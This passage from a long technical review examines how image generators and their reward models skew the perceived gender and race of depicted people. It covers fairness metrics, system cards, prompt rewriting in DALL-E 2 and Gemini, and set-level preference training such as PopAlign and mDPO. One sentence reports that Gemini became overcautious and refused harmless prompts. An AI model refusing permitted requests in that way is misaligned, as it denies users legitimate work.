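Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of prompts affects a generator's measured diversity. They tested eight openly available models on 300 neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a person", and on 450 prompts with loaded words: aggressive, compassionate, gentle, intelligent, poor, professional, successful, trustworthy and unprofessional, along with paraphrases of each. For each kind of prompt, they computed the normalised entropy of gender, age and race, then took the geometric mean of the three values (the cube root of their product). A model that draws only men scores zero, even if it varies age and race.

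From the scores for the loaded words, they then took the 10th percentile, which is close to the model's worst result.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Near-worst result on loaded words |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| SANA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Show-o | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flux.1-dev | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Bagel | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Harmon | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Blip3-o | 0.40 | 0.19 |

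SDXL has the most even mix on neutral prompts and the second least even on loaded ones. On gender alone, a score of 0.82 would mean a split of about three to one, and 0.29 a split of 95 to 5. Flux.1-dev is only fifth on neutral prompts, but its mix hardly changes when the prompt contains a loaded word. Chen and colleagues calculate a single fairness score by multiplying the two columns and taking the square root, which puts Flux.1-dev first at 0.68 and SDXL sixth or lower at 0.48. They also use this score to evaluate their own training method, Fair-GRPO.

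These results help to explain how SDXL can have the best neutral score here and still draw too many men when the prompt mentions a job. Chen and colleagues note that neutral requests for a picture of a person often produce mostly women. A generator can draw many women for those requests but few for prompts that mention a job, so its neutral results don't help a user who asks for a software engineer.

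The scores treat equal shares as ideal for every attribute, including age. A generator that reproduced a country's real age structure would lose points unless a third of that country's people were over 60. Entropy does not show which group dominates, so a low score on "gentle" could mean that the images showed nearly all women or nearly all men.

### What developers publish

When OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o in March 2025, it released its own figures comparing the generator with its predecessor, DALL-E 3, in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI generated 20 results for each prompt, using prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and prompts for groups, such as three construction workers.

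| Measure of gender | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, prompts for individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts for individuals with both genders in 20 results | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy, prompts for individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Men, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| Prompts for groups with both genders in 20 results | 95% | 100% |
| Entropy, prompts for groups | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Women made up 21% of the newer model's pictures of individuals, but the typical prompt produced a less mixed set than that overall share suggests. If every prompt had produced women at a rate of 21%, about 99% of prompts would have shown both perceived genders within 20 pictures, and the entropy would have been 0.74. Only 46% of prompts did, and the entropy was 0.27. Much of the overall mix must therefore come from combining prompts that produced nearly all women with prompts that produced nearly all men,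 which is the pattern that the Midjourney audit could not rule out.

The 46% figure is generous because a prompt counts as mixed if even one of its 20 pictures differs from the rest. A generator that draws women in 6% of its pictures would pass this test 71% of the time.

Pictures of groups are much more balanced. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that a picture of three people contains a small set. A rater who wants a mixed team can choose a picture that shows one, so ordinary training on single outputs can reward the mix. Photographs of teams in the training data may also contain more women than portraits do. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

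In pictures of individuals, the share of people classified as white fell from 90% to 67%, the share classified as Black rose from 0% to 19%, and the share classified as East Asian fell from 7% to 2%. Measured by entropy, which rose from 0.13 to 0.36, the change is an improvement, but a user hoping to see more East Asian people would disagree.

OpenAI states that its data do not imply one correct balance, and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region. It eventually aims to adapt unspecified prompts to the user's location. Yet it names entropy and the frequency of mixed results as its key measures of progress. Both are highest when every group appears equally often, so a generator that exactly matched a country's workforce would score worse than one that depicted all groups equally.

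#### The system cards of 2026

The documents that accompany newer image models contain no comparable figures. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, cover harmful content, biological and cyber risks, and ways to identify generated images. In the April tests, an automated grader examined 3,112 pictures made from prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules. Taking into account what its filters would have blocked, OpenAI reports a safe result for 99.1% of the pictures.

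Such tests judge each picture separately, so a hundred pictures of male engineers would count as a hundred safe pictures. The September card adds results for hateful content, but the same hundred pictures would pass that test too, because none of them is hateful.

Google's main published measures also concern single pictures. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), released in February, people compared results side by side, and Google converted their choices into Elo ratings for overall preference, visual quality and several kinds of editing. The product page mentions evaluations of "representation", so Google may have measured the mix across pictures, but neither document gives a figure.

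This gap is significant because people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, by the company's own count, as reported in Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). The detailed figures are from March 2025, and OpenAI has released several new versions of the generator since then, so the figures cannot show whether the mix has improved. To find out, an independent auditor would have to retest the generator after every update.

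### Imposing a mix by rewriting prompts

Companies can change the mix without retraining the generator. A second program edits the user's prompt before the generator receives it, adding variation that training on single outputs failed to produce. When a user asks for "a doctor", for instance, the program might add "woman" or "man" with equal probability. If the generator follows the added word, about half of the pictures will show women, whether the share would otherwise have been 6% or 70%.

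The program has to be able to add either word. Adding "woman" to about 47% of requests would raise a 6% share of women to an even mix, but the same rule would increase the skew in a generator that already draws mostly women for "nurse".

#### DALL-E 2 in 2022

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 that would make its pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company said it applied the technique at the system level whenever a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. It did not explain what the technique did to the prompt, but users soon found evidence that it added words. When they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the text, some of the signs included words such as "black" or "female", which the users had not typed.

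OpenAI reported that after the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This shows that users noticed more variety, but not that the mix of people matched the world's population, which was the stated aim, or that users preferred the new pictures.

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI moved the rewriting into ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts that the generator received. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduces ChatGPT's instructions, including OpenAI's rules on safety, fairness and copyright. Such instructions do not guarantee a mix. When OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT for its 2025 addendum, 65% of the prompts for individuals still produced 20 pictures of the same perceived gender. OpenAI may have changed the instructions by then.

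#### Gemini in 2024

In February 2024, Google enabled its chatbot Gemini to generate pictures of people. Within weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures. Requests for German soldiers from 1943 produced Black and Asian people in uniform, and requests for US senators from the 1800s produced women of colour. Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for the product, explained the failure the next day. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want a range. But the tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce one. His examples were requests for a specific kind of person, such as a Black teacher in a classroom, and for people in particular historical or cultural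 settings. He added that the model had become far too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

Google did not say how much of this tuning changed the model and how much changed the prompts. Users who got Gemini to reveal its instructions reported that it was instructed to add gender and ethnicity terms to requests for images of people.

Variety in the people shown is a property of a set of pictures, but Google imposed it by adding words to individual prompts. This does no harm when the prompt asks for a football player, since a picture of any player is a good answer. But a prompt for a German soldier in 1943 already determines who should appear, so the added words turn a good answer into a bad one, and variety across a hundred pictures could not make up for errors in the individual ones.

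OpenAI's condition for DALL-E 2, that the prompt must not specify race or gender, would not have prevented this. A program could find the word "Black" in "a Black teacher" and leave the prompt unchanged. "A US senator in the 1800s" contains no such word, so a program would need historical information to detect that the date excludes most of the variation the rule would add.

Raters can recognise from a single picture that it contradicts the prompt. A developer could therefore use judgements of single outputs to reject such pictures, and apply a rule about the set only where the prompt leaves the choice open.

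OpenAI's 2025 addendum tests both parts of this division. The first test measures variety on open prompts, and the second uses prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation. The depicted people matched its expectations in 92% of cases for DALL-E 3 and 97% for the newer generator. If a user explicitly asks for an inaccurate picture, OpenAI wants the model to comply. The earlier example of a doctor in the 1920s fits neither test well, because the first always counts more variety as better and the second counts any variety as an error.

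### Letting the user state the target

DALL-E 2 and Gemini applied a target that users could neither see nor change. In the system by Nizam and Davis, the user declares the target. Their method, target-based prompting, works in these steps:

1. The user asks for a picture and chooses a target.
2. A language model identifies the subject of the prompt, for example "doctor". If the target depends on statistics, it looks up the proportions and returns them with its sources and a confidence score.
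3. The language model writes one prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
4. The system divides the pictures among these prompts. With $N$ pictures in total, a group with target share $q_i$ gets $q_i N$ of them, rounded to the nearest whole number.
5. A program measures the skin tones in the finished pictures and stores the result alongside the target.

The system decides on the set before it generates any picture. Each picture then has a prompt that names a group, so a rater or a reward model can judge whether that single picture is correct.

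Nizam and Davis tested the method on 30 occupations and six other prompts, generating 50 pictures per prompt for each target. Their main generator was Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion. In its ordinary pictures of high-status occupations, 69% of people had the second-lightest of six skin types, and fewer than 2% had one of the two darkest. When the target was equal shares of the racial groups that the language model listed, these figures became 27% and 30%. When Nizam and Davis chose unequal targets, the skin tones shifted in the intended direction.

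The error scores are less reliable than the shares. At least 69% of skin tones are light and under 2% are dark, so the squared distance from equal shares of light, medium and dark must be at least 0.22, but the published baseline for high-status occupations is 0.179. Several of the percentage improvements listed for DALL-E 2 also don't match the errors listed beside them.

#### Why added words can overshoot

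The comparison with older methods shows why adding words to a prompt may not be enough. The goal was for one third of pictures to show dark skin tones. EntiGen, which alters prompts with a fixed set of variations, produced them in 78% of pictures of high-status occupations and 93% of low-status ones. ITI-GEN, which learns its additions from reference photographs, also overshot the goal. On average, both were further from equal shares than the unaltered generator.

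Nizam and Davis attribute this to the captions that generators learn from. People describing a photograph mention dark skin more often than light skin, which they tend to treat as the default. Adding "dark skin" to a prompt therefore changes the pictures a lot, while adding "light skin" hardly changes them. Assigning a fixed number of pictures to each group limits the effect, because even a prompt that changes the output a lot affects only the pictures made from it.

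#### What fixed quotas leave out

The rounding in step 4 works well for 50 pictures but poorly for four. The 5.8% share of Black doctors in the earlier example rounds to zero in a set of eight or fewer, so users who always ask for sets that small would never see a Black doctor. The system could instead pick the group for each picture at random, with probability equal to the group's share. The mix would then vary from set to set but match the shares on average, and 21% of sets of four would include a Black doctor.

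Either way, the program that assigns the prompts has to keep track of more than one picture. Some products could already do this. For example, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make several pictures from one prompt in its thinking mode, although OpenAI does not mention using this to control the mix of people in them.

Historical prompts remain a weak point. When the system has no reliable statistics for a prompt, it gives each of the six skin types an equal share of the pictures. This suits "a smiling person", for which over 80% of the ordinary pictures had one of the two lightest skin types. But the system may also lack statistics for a medieval monk, and it would then use the same equal shares regardless of where the user meant the monk to live. Nizam and Davis tested no historical prompts, so it is unclear how often their system would repeat Gemini's mistake.

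The added words may also change more than skin tone. A prompt for "a doctor who is Black" could produce a different hospital, different clothes or a different expression from a prompt for "a doctor who is White". Nizam and Davis did not test for this. If it happens, the set can have exactly the declared mix while the pictures of one group are worse than those of another, and a rater comparing a picture from each group would no longer judge them a tie.

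## Tests of whether reward models are neutral between people

A reward model that has learned a tie between a picture of a woman and a picture of a man gives both the same score. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether widely used image-scoring methods do this. Three of them, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, use models trained on human judgements of pictures. Two others, CLIP and VQAScore, measure how well a picture matches its prompt.

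### Scoring matched pictures

The more direct of their two tests uses sets of matched pictures, in which the face or scene stays much the same while the perceived race or gender changes. One collection, CausalFace, contains faces, and two others, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, show people in various jobs and settings. For each prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse", Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted the equation

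$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error},$$

where $s$ is the score in standard deviations. (These coefficients have nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) If a reward model scored the pictures as ties, all the coefficients except $\beta_0$ would be zero, apart from chance.

The gender gaps were often not zero, especially for occupations. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps, an average of 27.4 named an occupation rather than a trait such as "honest" or "poor". The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also indicate the job.

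The gaps also followed US employment statistics. Men's faces tended to score higher for mostly male occupations, and women's faces for mostly female ones. But men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women's faces did not score higher for mostly male ones.

Giving a higher score to whichever gender is more common in an occupation does not make a generator match the occupation's gender mix. If 20% of the people in an occupation are women, a higher score for men rewards the generator for drawing more men, even when 80% of the people it draws are already men.

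HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest for both positive prompts and negative ones such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones.

The test has two weaknesses. Matched pictures sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details, which may account for part of a gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues also assumed the ties without asking people to compare the pictures. This matters most for the faces, because a rater who sees a face without a hospital behind it may well think that a woman matches "nurse" better, just as raters of search results thought the majority gender was a better match.

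### Changing a picture to raise its score

Their other experiment follows a reward model's score from one picture to the next. It uses generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. A method called ReNO leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the noise, over 100 steps, to raise the score:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\big[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\big].$$

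Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $G$ the generator, $p$ the prompt and $R$ the reward model. $K$ keeps the noise similar to what the generator normally receives, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward.

To see whether this changes who is in the picture, Abdel Magid and colleagues needed starting pictures of many kinds of people, all made from prompts that mention neither race nor gender. They proceeded as follows:

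1. They combined four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, which gives 120 descriptions such as "Black female doctor".
2. For each description, the generator FLUX.1-dev drew three reference pictures.
3. A program searched for noise that would make the tested generator draw a similar person from a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital".
4. ReNO adjusted that noise, still with the neutral prompt.
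5. A classifier labelled the picture before and after by comparing it with photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender.

With HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that first showed a non-White person ended up classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. For Black subjects alone, the share exceeded 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Pictures first classified as White overwhelmingly stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the pictures labelled female into pictures labelled male, and CLIP did the same to more than 26%.

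#### Separating the score from the generator

The reward model may not be the only cause. The generators rarely draw a Black female doctor from a neutral prompt, which is why step 3 needed a search. Noise that produces one is therefore unusual, and almost any adjustment might move it towards noise that produces the generators' typical doctor.

To measure this effect, Abdel Magid and colleagues added a control that replaces the reward model with a formula for how much fine detail a picture contains. The formula is not trained on data, so it cannot contain a preference from raters or captions. If using it changed people's race as often as using HPS does, the reward models would not be responsible. But the written results do not include how often it did. The control is also described inconsistently, with a score that rises with fine detail in the main text but falls with it in the supplement's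 formula.

Lowering the reward instead of raising it gives better evidence. When ReNO did this, pictures of non-White people kept their classification more often. With HPS and ImageReward, more pictures of people from other groups also came to be classified as Black. If the generator alone caused the drift towards White subjects, the drift should not depend so strongly on whether ReNO raises or lowers the reward.

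#### Noise optimisation and ordinary training

These percentages do not predict how ordinary training would change the mix of people in a generator's pictures. ReNO optimizes each picture separately to raise its reward score, while training changes the generator, usually with a KL penalty. The starting pictures also come from a search for people who rarely appear in the generator's output.

Even a neutral score could change who appears in a picture. A generator might draw White men more sharply than anyone else because it learned from more photographs of them. Adjusting the noise to raise a score for sharpness alone could then turn a slightly blurred Black woman into a sharp White man, even though the score would rate equally sharp pictures of the two the same. The experiment is therefore most informative about products that adjust noise in this way. Its relevance to training depends on the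 matched pictures, which show that some scores differ between similar pictures of different people.

The noise experiment also used another set of prompts, which named the person's gender. With these prompts, optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin rose 2.3 times as much for women. Counting women and men would not detect these differences, because a generator could produce equal numbers of each and still depict them differently.

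### From human labels to generated video

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias from human choices, through the reward models trained on them, to the videos a generator produces after training on those rewards. Their framework, VideoBiasEval, covers 42 activities, such as baking and driving.

The analysis began with pairs of pictures in which one shows a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2.0, raters preferred the pictures of men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the pictures of women for 11 of 18. Neither result is conclusive. If each activity were a coin toss, at least 18 of 26 would favour men about 4% of the time, and at least 11 of 18 would favour women about 24% of the time.

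They then used FLUX to generate 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, and scored them against prompts that left out the gender, such as "an East Asian person is baking cookies". Finally, they trained a video generator separately with each of three reward models.

| Reward model used in training | Men's score minus women's | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
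|---|---|---|---|
| none | (no score) | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |

The score gaps are in standard deviations, and the percentages are calculated from the published indices. In each case, the videos shifted toward the group that scored higher. A preference for women of only about a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall of 20 to 30 percentage points in the share of men. This fits the earlier argument that training magnifies small gaps.

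These averages hide differences between groups. PickScore favours women by 0.35 among pictures of Latino people and men by 0.15 among pictures of Indian people. Little of PickScore's average gap can come from Pick-a-Pic, because CLIP, the network its developers started from, already had a gap of −0.07.

The last column of the table contradicts Cai and colleagues' conclusion that HPSv2.1 reduced the excess of White people. Their index is supposed to subtract one seventh from each group's share of the videos, but several values are below minus one seventh, which would require a negative number of videos. The values fit if the index instead subtracts an equal share based only on the groups that appeared, of which there were four before training and two afterwards. On that reading, White people appeared in 374 of 420 videos before training with HPSv2.1 and in 390 afterwards, so the same training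 made the videos more balanced by gender but less balanced by ethnicity.

Reward models don't always have such a clear effect on gender. The video generator T2V-Turbo was trained using HPSv2.1 and two other models. HPSv2.1 slightly favours women, but the share of men in T2V-Turbo's output was 92%, compared with 88% for its base generator. The other two models, or differences in the training, may have outweighed the effect of HPSv2.1.

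The two studies also disagree about race. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks White people highest, while Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scores White people below average and Middle Eastern people highest. One study used traits and occupations as prompts and the other used activities, and the pictures came from different sources. A developer who finds a reward model neutral on one set of prompts therefore can't assume it is neutral on others.

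### Equally good answers in text

The same question arises for language models, without any demographic categories. For a request such as "write a metaphor about time", many answers may be equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, 18,750 ratings in all. They also had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, then checked how well six leading reward models for text tracked the average human judgement.

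The correlation fell when Jiang and colleagues compared only answers of similar quality. They conclude that reward models score equally good answers differently, and that training will overvalue one of them.

The fall in correlation is weak evidence for this, because narrowing the range of quality lowers a correlation by itself. If a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, and researchers keep only answers whose ratings vary half as much, the correlation drops to about 0.35, assuming the model's errors stay the same size. If the answers were exactly tied, their average ratings would differ only by chance, and even a perfect reward model could not predict those differences. The selection was also loose, since the strictest set of similar pairs still contained 60% of all pairs.

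A better test would compare the score gap between tied answers with the gap between answers that raters clearly rank. The individual ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected would make this possible because they include pairs that many raters called similar.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge *Artificial Hivemind*'s claims about how repetitive language models are, but not its results on reward models. They still found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models compared time to a river.

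### A preference for the familiar

One possible cause of such concentration is that raters like familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and says it appears in real preference data and plays a central role in mode collapse.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that raters add $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the score of an answer, so that answers the base model finds more probable receive a bonus. For answers of equal quality, the optimum of training with a KL penalty then becomes

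$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares the odds. A model that compares time to a river in 80% of its answers and to a weaver in the other 20% would use the river in 94% after training. If raters of pictures gave the same kind of bonus to the more common gender, a generator that draws women in 6% of its pictures of doctors would draw them in 0.4% after training.

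Typicality bias always increases the base model's existing skew, so it would produce more male engineers and more female nurses. A fixed bonus for men or women would not always increase that skew.

Whether this is an error depends on why the raters pick the familiar answer. If they find its wording easier to read, they prefer it, and the reward model correctly scores it higher. If they pick it only because they have to pick something, the answers are tied, and the reward model should score them equally.

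Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write several answers, with the probability of each, and leave the reward unchanged. A single output then contains a small set of answers, much as a picture of a team contains several people.

### Wrongly broken ties and missing preferences for a mix

Better data could repair a reward model that breaks ties wrongly. Developers could let raters declare ties, collect many matched pairs of pictures that differ in perceived gender, and train the reward model to score both pictures in each pair equally. They could then repeat the matched-picture test on new prompts to see whether the gaps had closed.

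But even a perfectly neutral reward model could not reward a mix. Suppose a product draws four equally good pictures for each request and shows only the one with the highest score. A neutral score would leave the choice to chance, while a biased score might always put a man slightly ahead of a woman.

| Women among the generator's pictures | Women shown with a neutral score | Women shown when men always score higher |
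|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 6% | 6% | 0.001% |

With the biased score, a user sees a woman only when all four pictures show women. Repairing the score is worthwhile because it would prevent this loss. But if the generator draws women 6% of the time, users will still see women 6% of the time, however accurately the repaired score reflects raters' opinions of each picture.

Cai and colleagues faced this limit when they decided not to train a neutral reward model. Their video generator already showed mostly men, and they argued that a neutral score would reinforce the imbalance. In theory, a neutral score would leave the optimal mix unchanged, although the mix can still drift during training. They did not test one, so their experiments don't show whether it would have reinforced the imbalance.

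Researchers built a reward model that favours women. They trained it on 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity, with the picture of the woman always labelled the winner. Training a video model with this reward reduced the share of men in its videos from 90% to 65%. A version in which the man always won raised the share to 98%.

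The reward that favours women helped because it was biased in the opposite direction to the generator. But nothing in its labels would stop the shift at 50%. Cai and colleagues suggest varying the proportion of pairs won by men and by women until the generator is balanced. This could work, but the developer would have to keep measuring the mix across many outputs and adjusting the data.

### When ordinary preference training narrows the gap

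Training on single outputs does not always make the mix worse, and sometimes improves it, even if such training cannot express a preference for a mix. Li and colleagues measured the gender gap in images from SDXL, where lower values are closer to equal shares. Plain SDXL had a gap of 0.417, while a version trained with DPO on ordinary comparisons had a gap of 0.294, about 30% smaller.

This result does not contradict the argument about scores, since a score that favours women narrows the gap in a generator that draws too many men. Pick-a-Pic is a plausible source of such a score because its raters preferred women for slightly more activities than they preferred men. The public DPO version of SDXL was trained on Pick-a-Pic. PickScore was too, and the video generator trained with PickScore shifted in the same direction. The result also suggests that typicality bias, which would have widened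 the gap, was absent or too weak to prevent the improvement.

Other explanations are possible. SDXL's pictures of women may have been better than its pictures of men in ways unrelated to gender, so raters had good reasons to choose them. The difference between the two gaps may also be partly due to chance. And if DPO-trained SDXL shares PickScore's tendency to sexualise women, the added pictures of women that narrow the gap could be worse.

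An audit of individual occupations could help distinguish between these explanations. If the generator learned a general preference for women from Pick-a-Pic, DPO should raise the share of women for "nurse" as well as for "engineer", which would make the images of nurses less balanced. If both occupations moved towards equal shares, a fixed bonus for women could not explain it, because the reward would have to favour women for "engineer" and men for "nurse", as the log-ratio bonus does.

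## Training on comparisons between groups of outputs

A reward that always favours women can correct a generator that draws too many men, but it keeps favouring women after the mix is even. Li and colleagues' PopAlign and Wang and colleagues' multi-sample DPO (mDPO) therefore train on comparisons between sets of outputs. Each training example pairs a winning set with a losing set for the same prompt. Wang and colleagues also built a variant, mIPO.

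mDPO followed earlier work by its lead author on preserving a model's entropy during training. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences* (Wang, 2025) explains the change of approach by calling entropy "too crude" a way to control what a model produces. For instance, a gender split has the same entropy whether it is 6% women or 94%.

### Building the winning and losing sets

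Sampling the base model until it produces a balanced set would take too long. If SDXL draws women in 6% of its pictures of doctors, only about one set of ten in 7,000 will contain exactly five women. Li and colleagues built their sets in these steps instead:

1. ChatGPT wrote 300 prompts that name no gender or race, such as one about a botanist cataloguing plants in a forest.
2. SDXL drew 100 images for each of these prompts, which supplied the losing sets.
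3. The researchers added words for gender and race to each prompt, and SDXL drew 10 images for each extended version. These supplied the winning sets.
4. A face detector and a classifier checked that the images matched the added words. Pairs that failed the check were discarded, which removed many astronauts in helmets.
5. Both sets received the original, neutral prompt as their caption.

In the last step, the generator learns to draw both women and men when the prompt mentions neither, so the method works for ordinary users without anyone adding words to the prompt later.

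Wang and colleagues used the same approach with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 occupations, keeping ten for testing. Each winning set has six pictures, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The losing pictures come from the plain prompt. As with PopAlign, the researchers chose the target mix themselves.

### Carrying DPO over to sets

Write $G_w$ for the winning set and $G_l$ for the losing one. Both teams start by applying the Bradley-Terry model to whole sets:

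$$P(G_w \succ G_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,G_w) - r(x,G_l)\big).$$

At this point $r(x,G)$ can be any function of the set, so it could give a mixed pair a higher score than either uniform pair. The teams then repeat the DPO derivation with sets in place of single outputs. Maximising the expected set score minus a KL penalty gives

$$r(x,G) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(G \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

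and the term with $Z(x)$ cancels when one set's score is subtracted from the other's. To compute the probability of a set, both teams use the fact that a generator draws its outputs independently, so $\pi(G \mid x)$ is the product of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the outputs $y$ in the set. The logarithm turns this product into a sum.

Wang and colleagues also take the $k$-th root of the product, so that larger sets don't get larger scores. The sum becomes an average, and the mDPO loss is

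$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{y \in G_w} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{y \in G_l} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

With $k = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. mIPO extends Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one. If $D$ is the difference between the two averages without the factor $\beta$, mIPO minimises $(D - 1/(2\tau))^2$, where $\tau$ is a number the developer chooses.

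Averages over a few outputs are noisy, and their squares are too large on average. Wang and colleagues correct mIPO for this by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the loss. They have no such correction for mDPO, but in a simulation the resulting error shrank as the sets grew.

#### PopAlign's loss for one image at a time

A diffusion model needs a lot of memory to process a whole set in one step. Li and colleagues therefore replace the comparison of sets with a term for each image. Written for finished images instead of single denoising steps, PopAlign maximises

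$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\gamma\,\beta'\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mu\right)\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is $+1$ for an image from a winning set and $-1$ for one from a losing set. The constant $\beta'$ is proportional to $\beta$, and $\mu$ is the average log-ratio in the current batch.

Li and colleagues derive this as a lower bound on the objective for sets. The last inequality in their proof is reversed, but the bound is correct because $\log \sigma$ is concave, so its value at an average is never below the average of its values. However, maximizing a lower bound can give a different solution from maximizing the objective itself, and here that makes a large difference.

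### Results on images

To test PopAlign, Li and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 new prompts. They measured the gap as the Euclidean distance between the groups' shares of the generated images and equal shares. For gender, this distance is $\sqrt{2}\,|p - \tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the share of women, so it ranges from 0 to 0.71.

| Model | Gender gap | Race gap | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
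| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| SDXL with SFT on the winning sets | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| SDXL with PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| SDXL with ordinary DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL with ordinary DPO, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

If every prompt had the same split, the gender gaps would correspond to splits of about 80:20 for SDXL, 72:28 after SFT and 63:37 after PopAlign. Li and colleagues don't say whether they averaged each prompt's gap or pooled all 10,000 images. Pooling would let prompts that produce mostly women cancel out prompts that produce mostly men.

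PopAlign narrowed both gaps more than SFT did, without SFT's loss of quality. Human raters generally found PopAlign's sets more diverse and fair. Two methods that increase variety without training left gender gaps of 0.307 and 0.334.

The model still followed prompts that named a gender and race. The classifier's labels matched such prompts for 98.0% of PopAlign's images, compared with 99.8% for SDXL and 95.1% after SFT. On prompts written by Pick-a-Pic users, many of which don't involve people, PickScore stayed at 21.9 while HPS fell from 36.2 to 35.4. Because HPS and PickScore favor some groups of people over others, small changes in them may partly reflect who appears in the pictures.

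The developer still has to balance fairness against quality. When Li and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 1,000 to 5,000, quality improved but the gaps widened. Moving the centre $\mu$ towards the winning images' average reduced the gender gap to 0.170 but lowered HPS from 25.9 to 23.7. Moving it towards the losing images' average made training break down, because the push away from losing images was stronger than the pull towards winning ones.

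#### mDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Wang and colleagues report the Simpson index, averaged over occupations. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| SFT on the winning sets | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

SFT alone achieves about 85% of mDPO's improvement on both measures, and DPO does worse than SFT. The DPO and mDPO models also had 500 steps of SFT on the winning images before their own 5,000 steps of training, so much of their gain over the original model probably comes from imitating those images. With ten test occupations and no margins of error, differences this small could be due to chance.

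If every occupation had the same split, 0.353 could mean 23% women or 77%. The difference matters for mDPO because its loss may push the split past even. Wang and colleagues show sample pictures for several occupations that look more balanced than before, but they don't publish the gender shares after training or any measure of image quality.

### Results on numbers and stories

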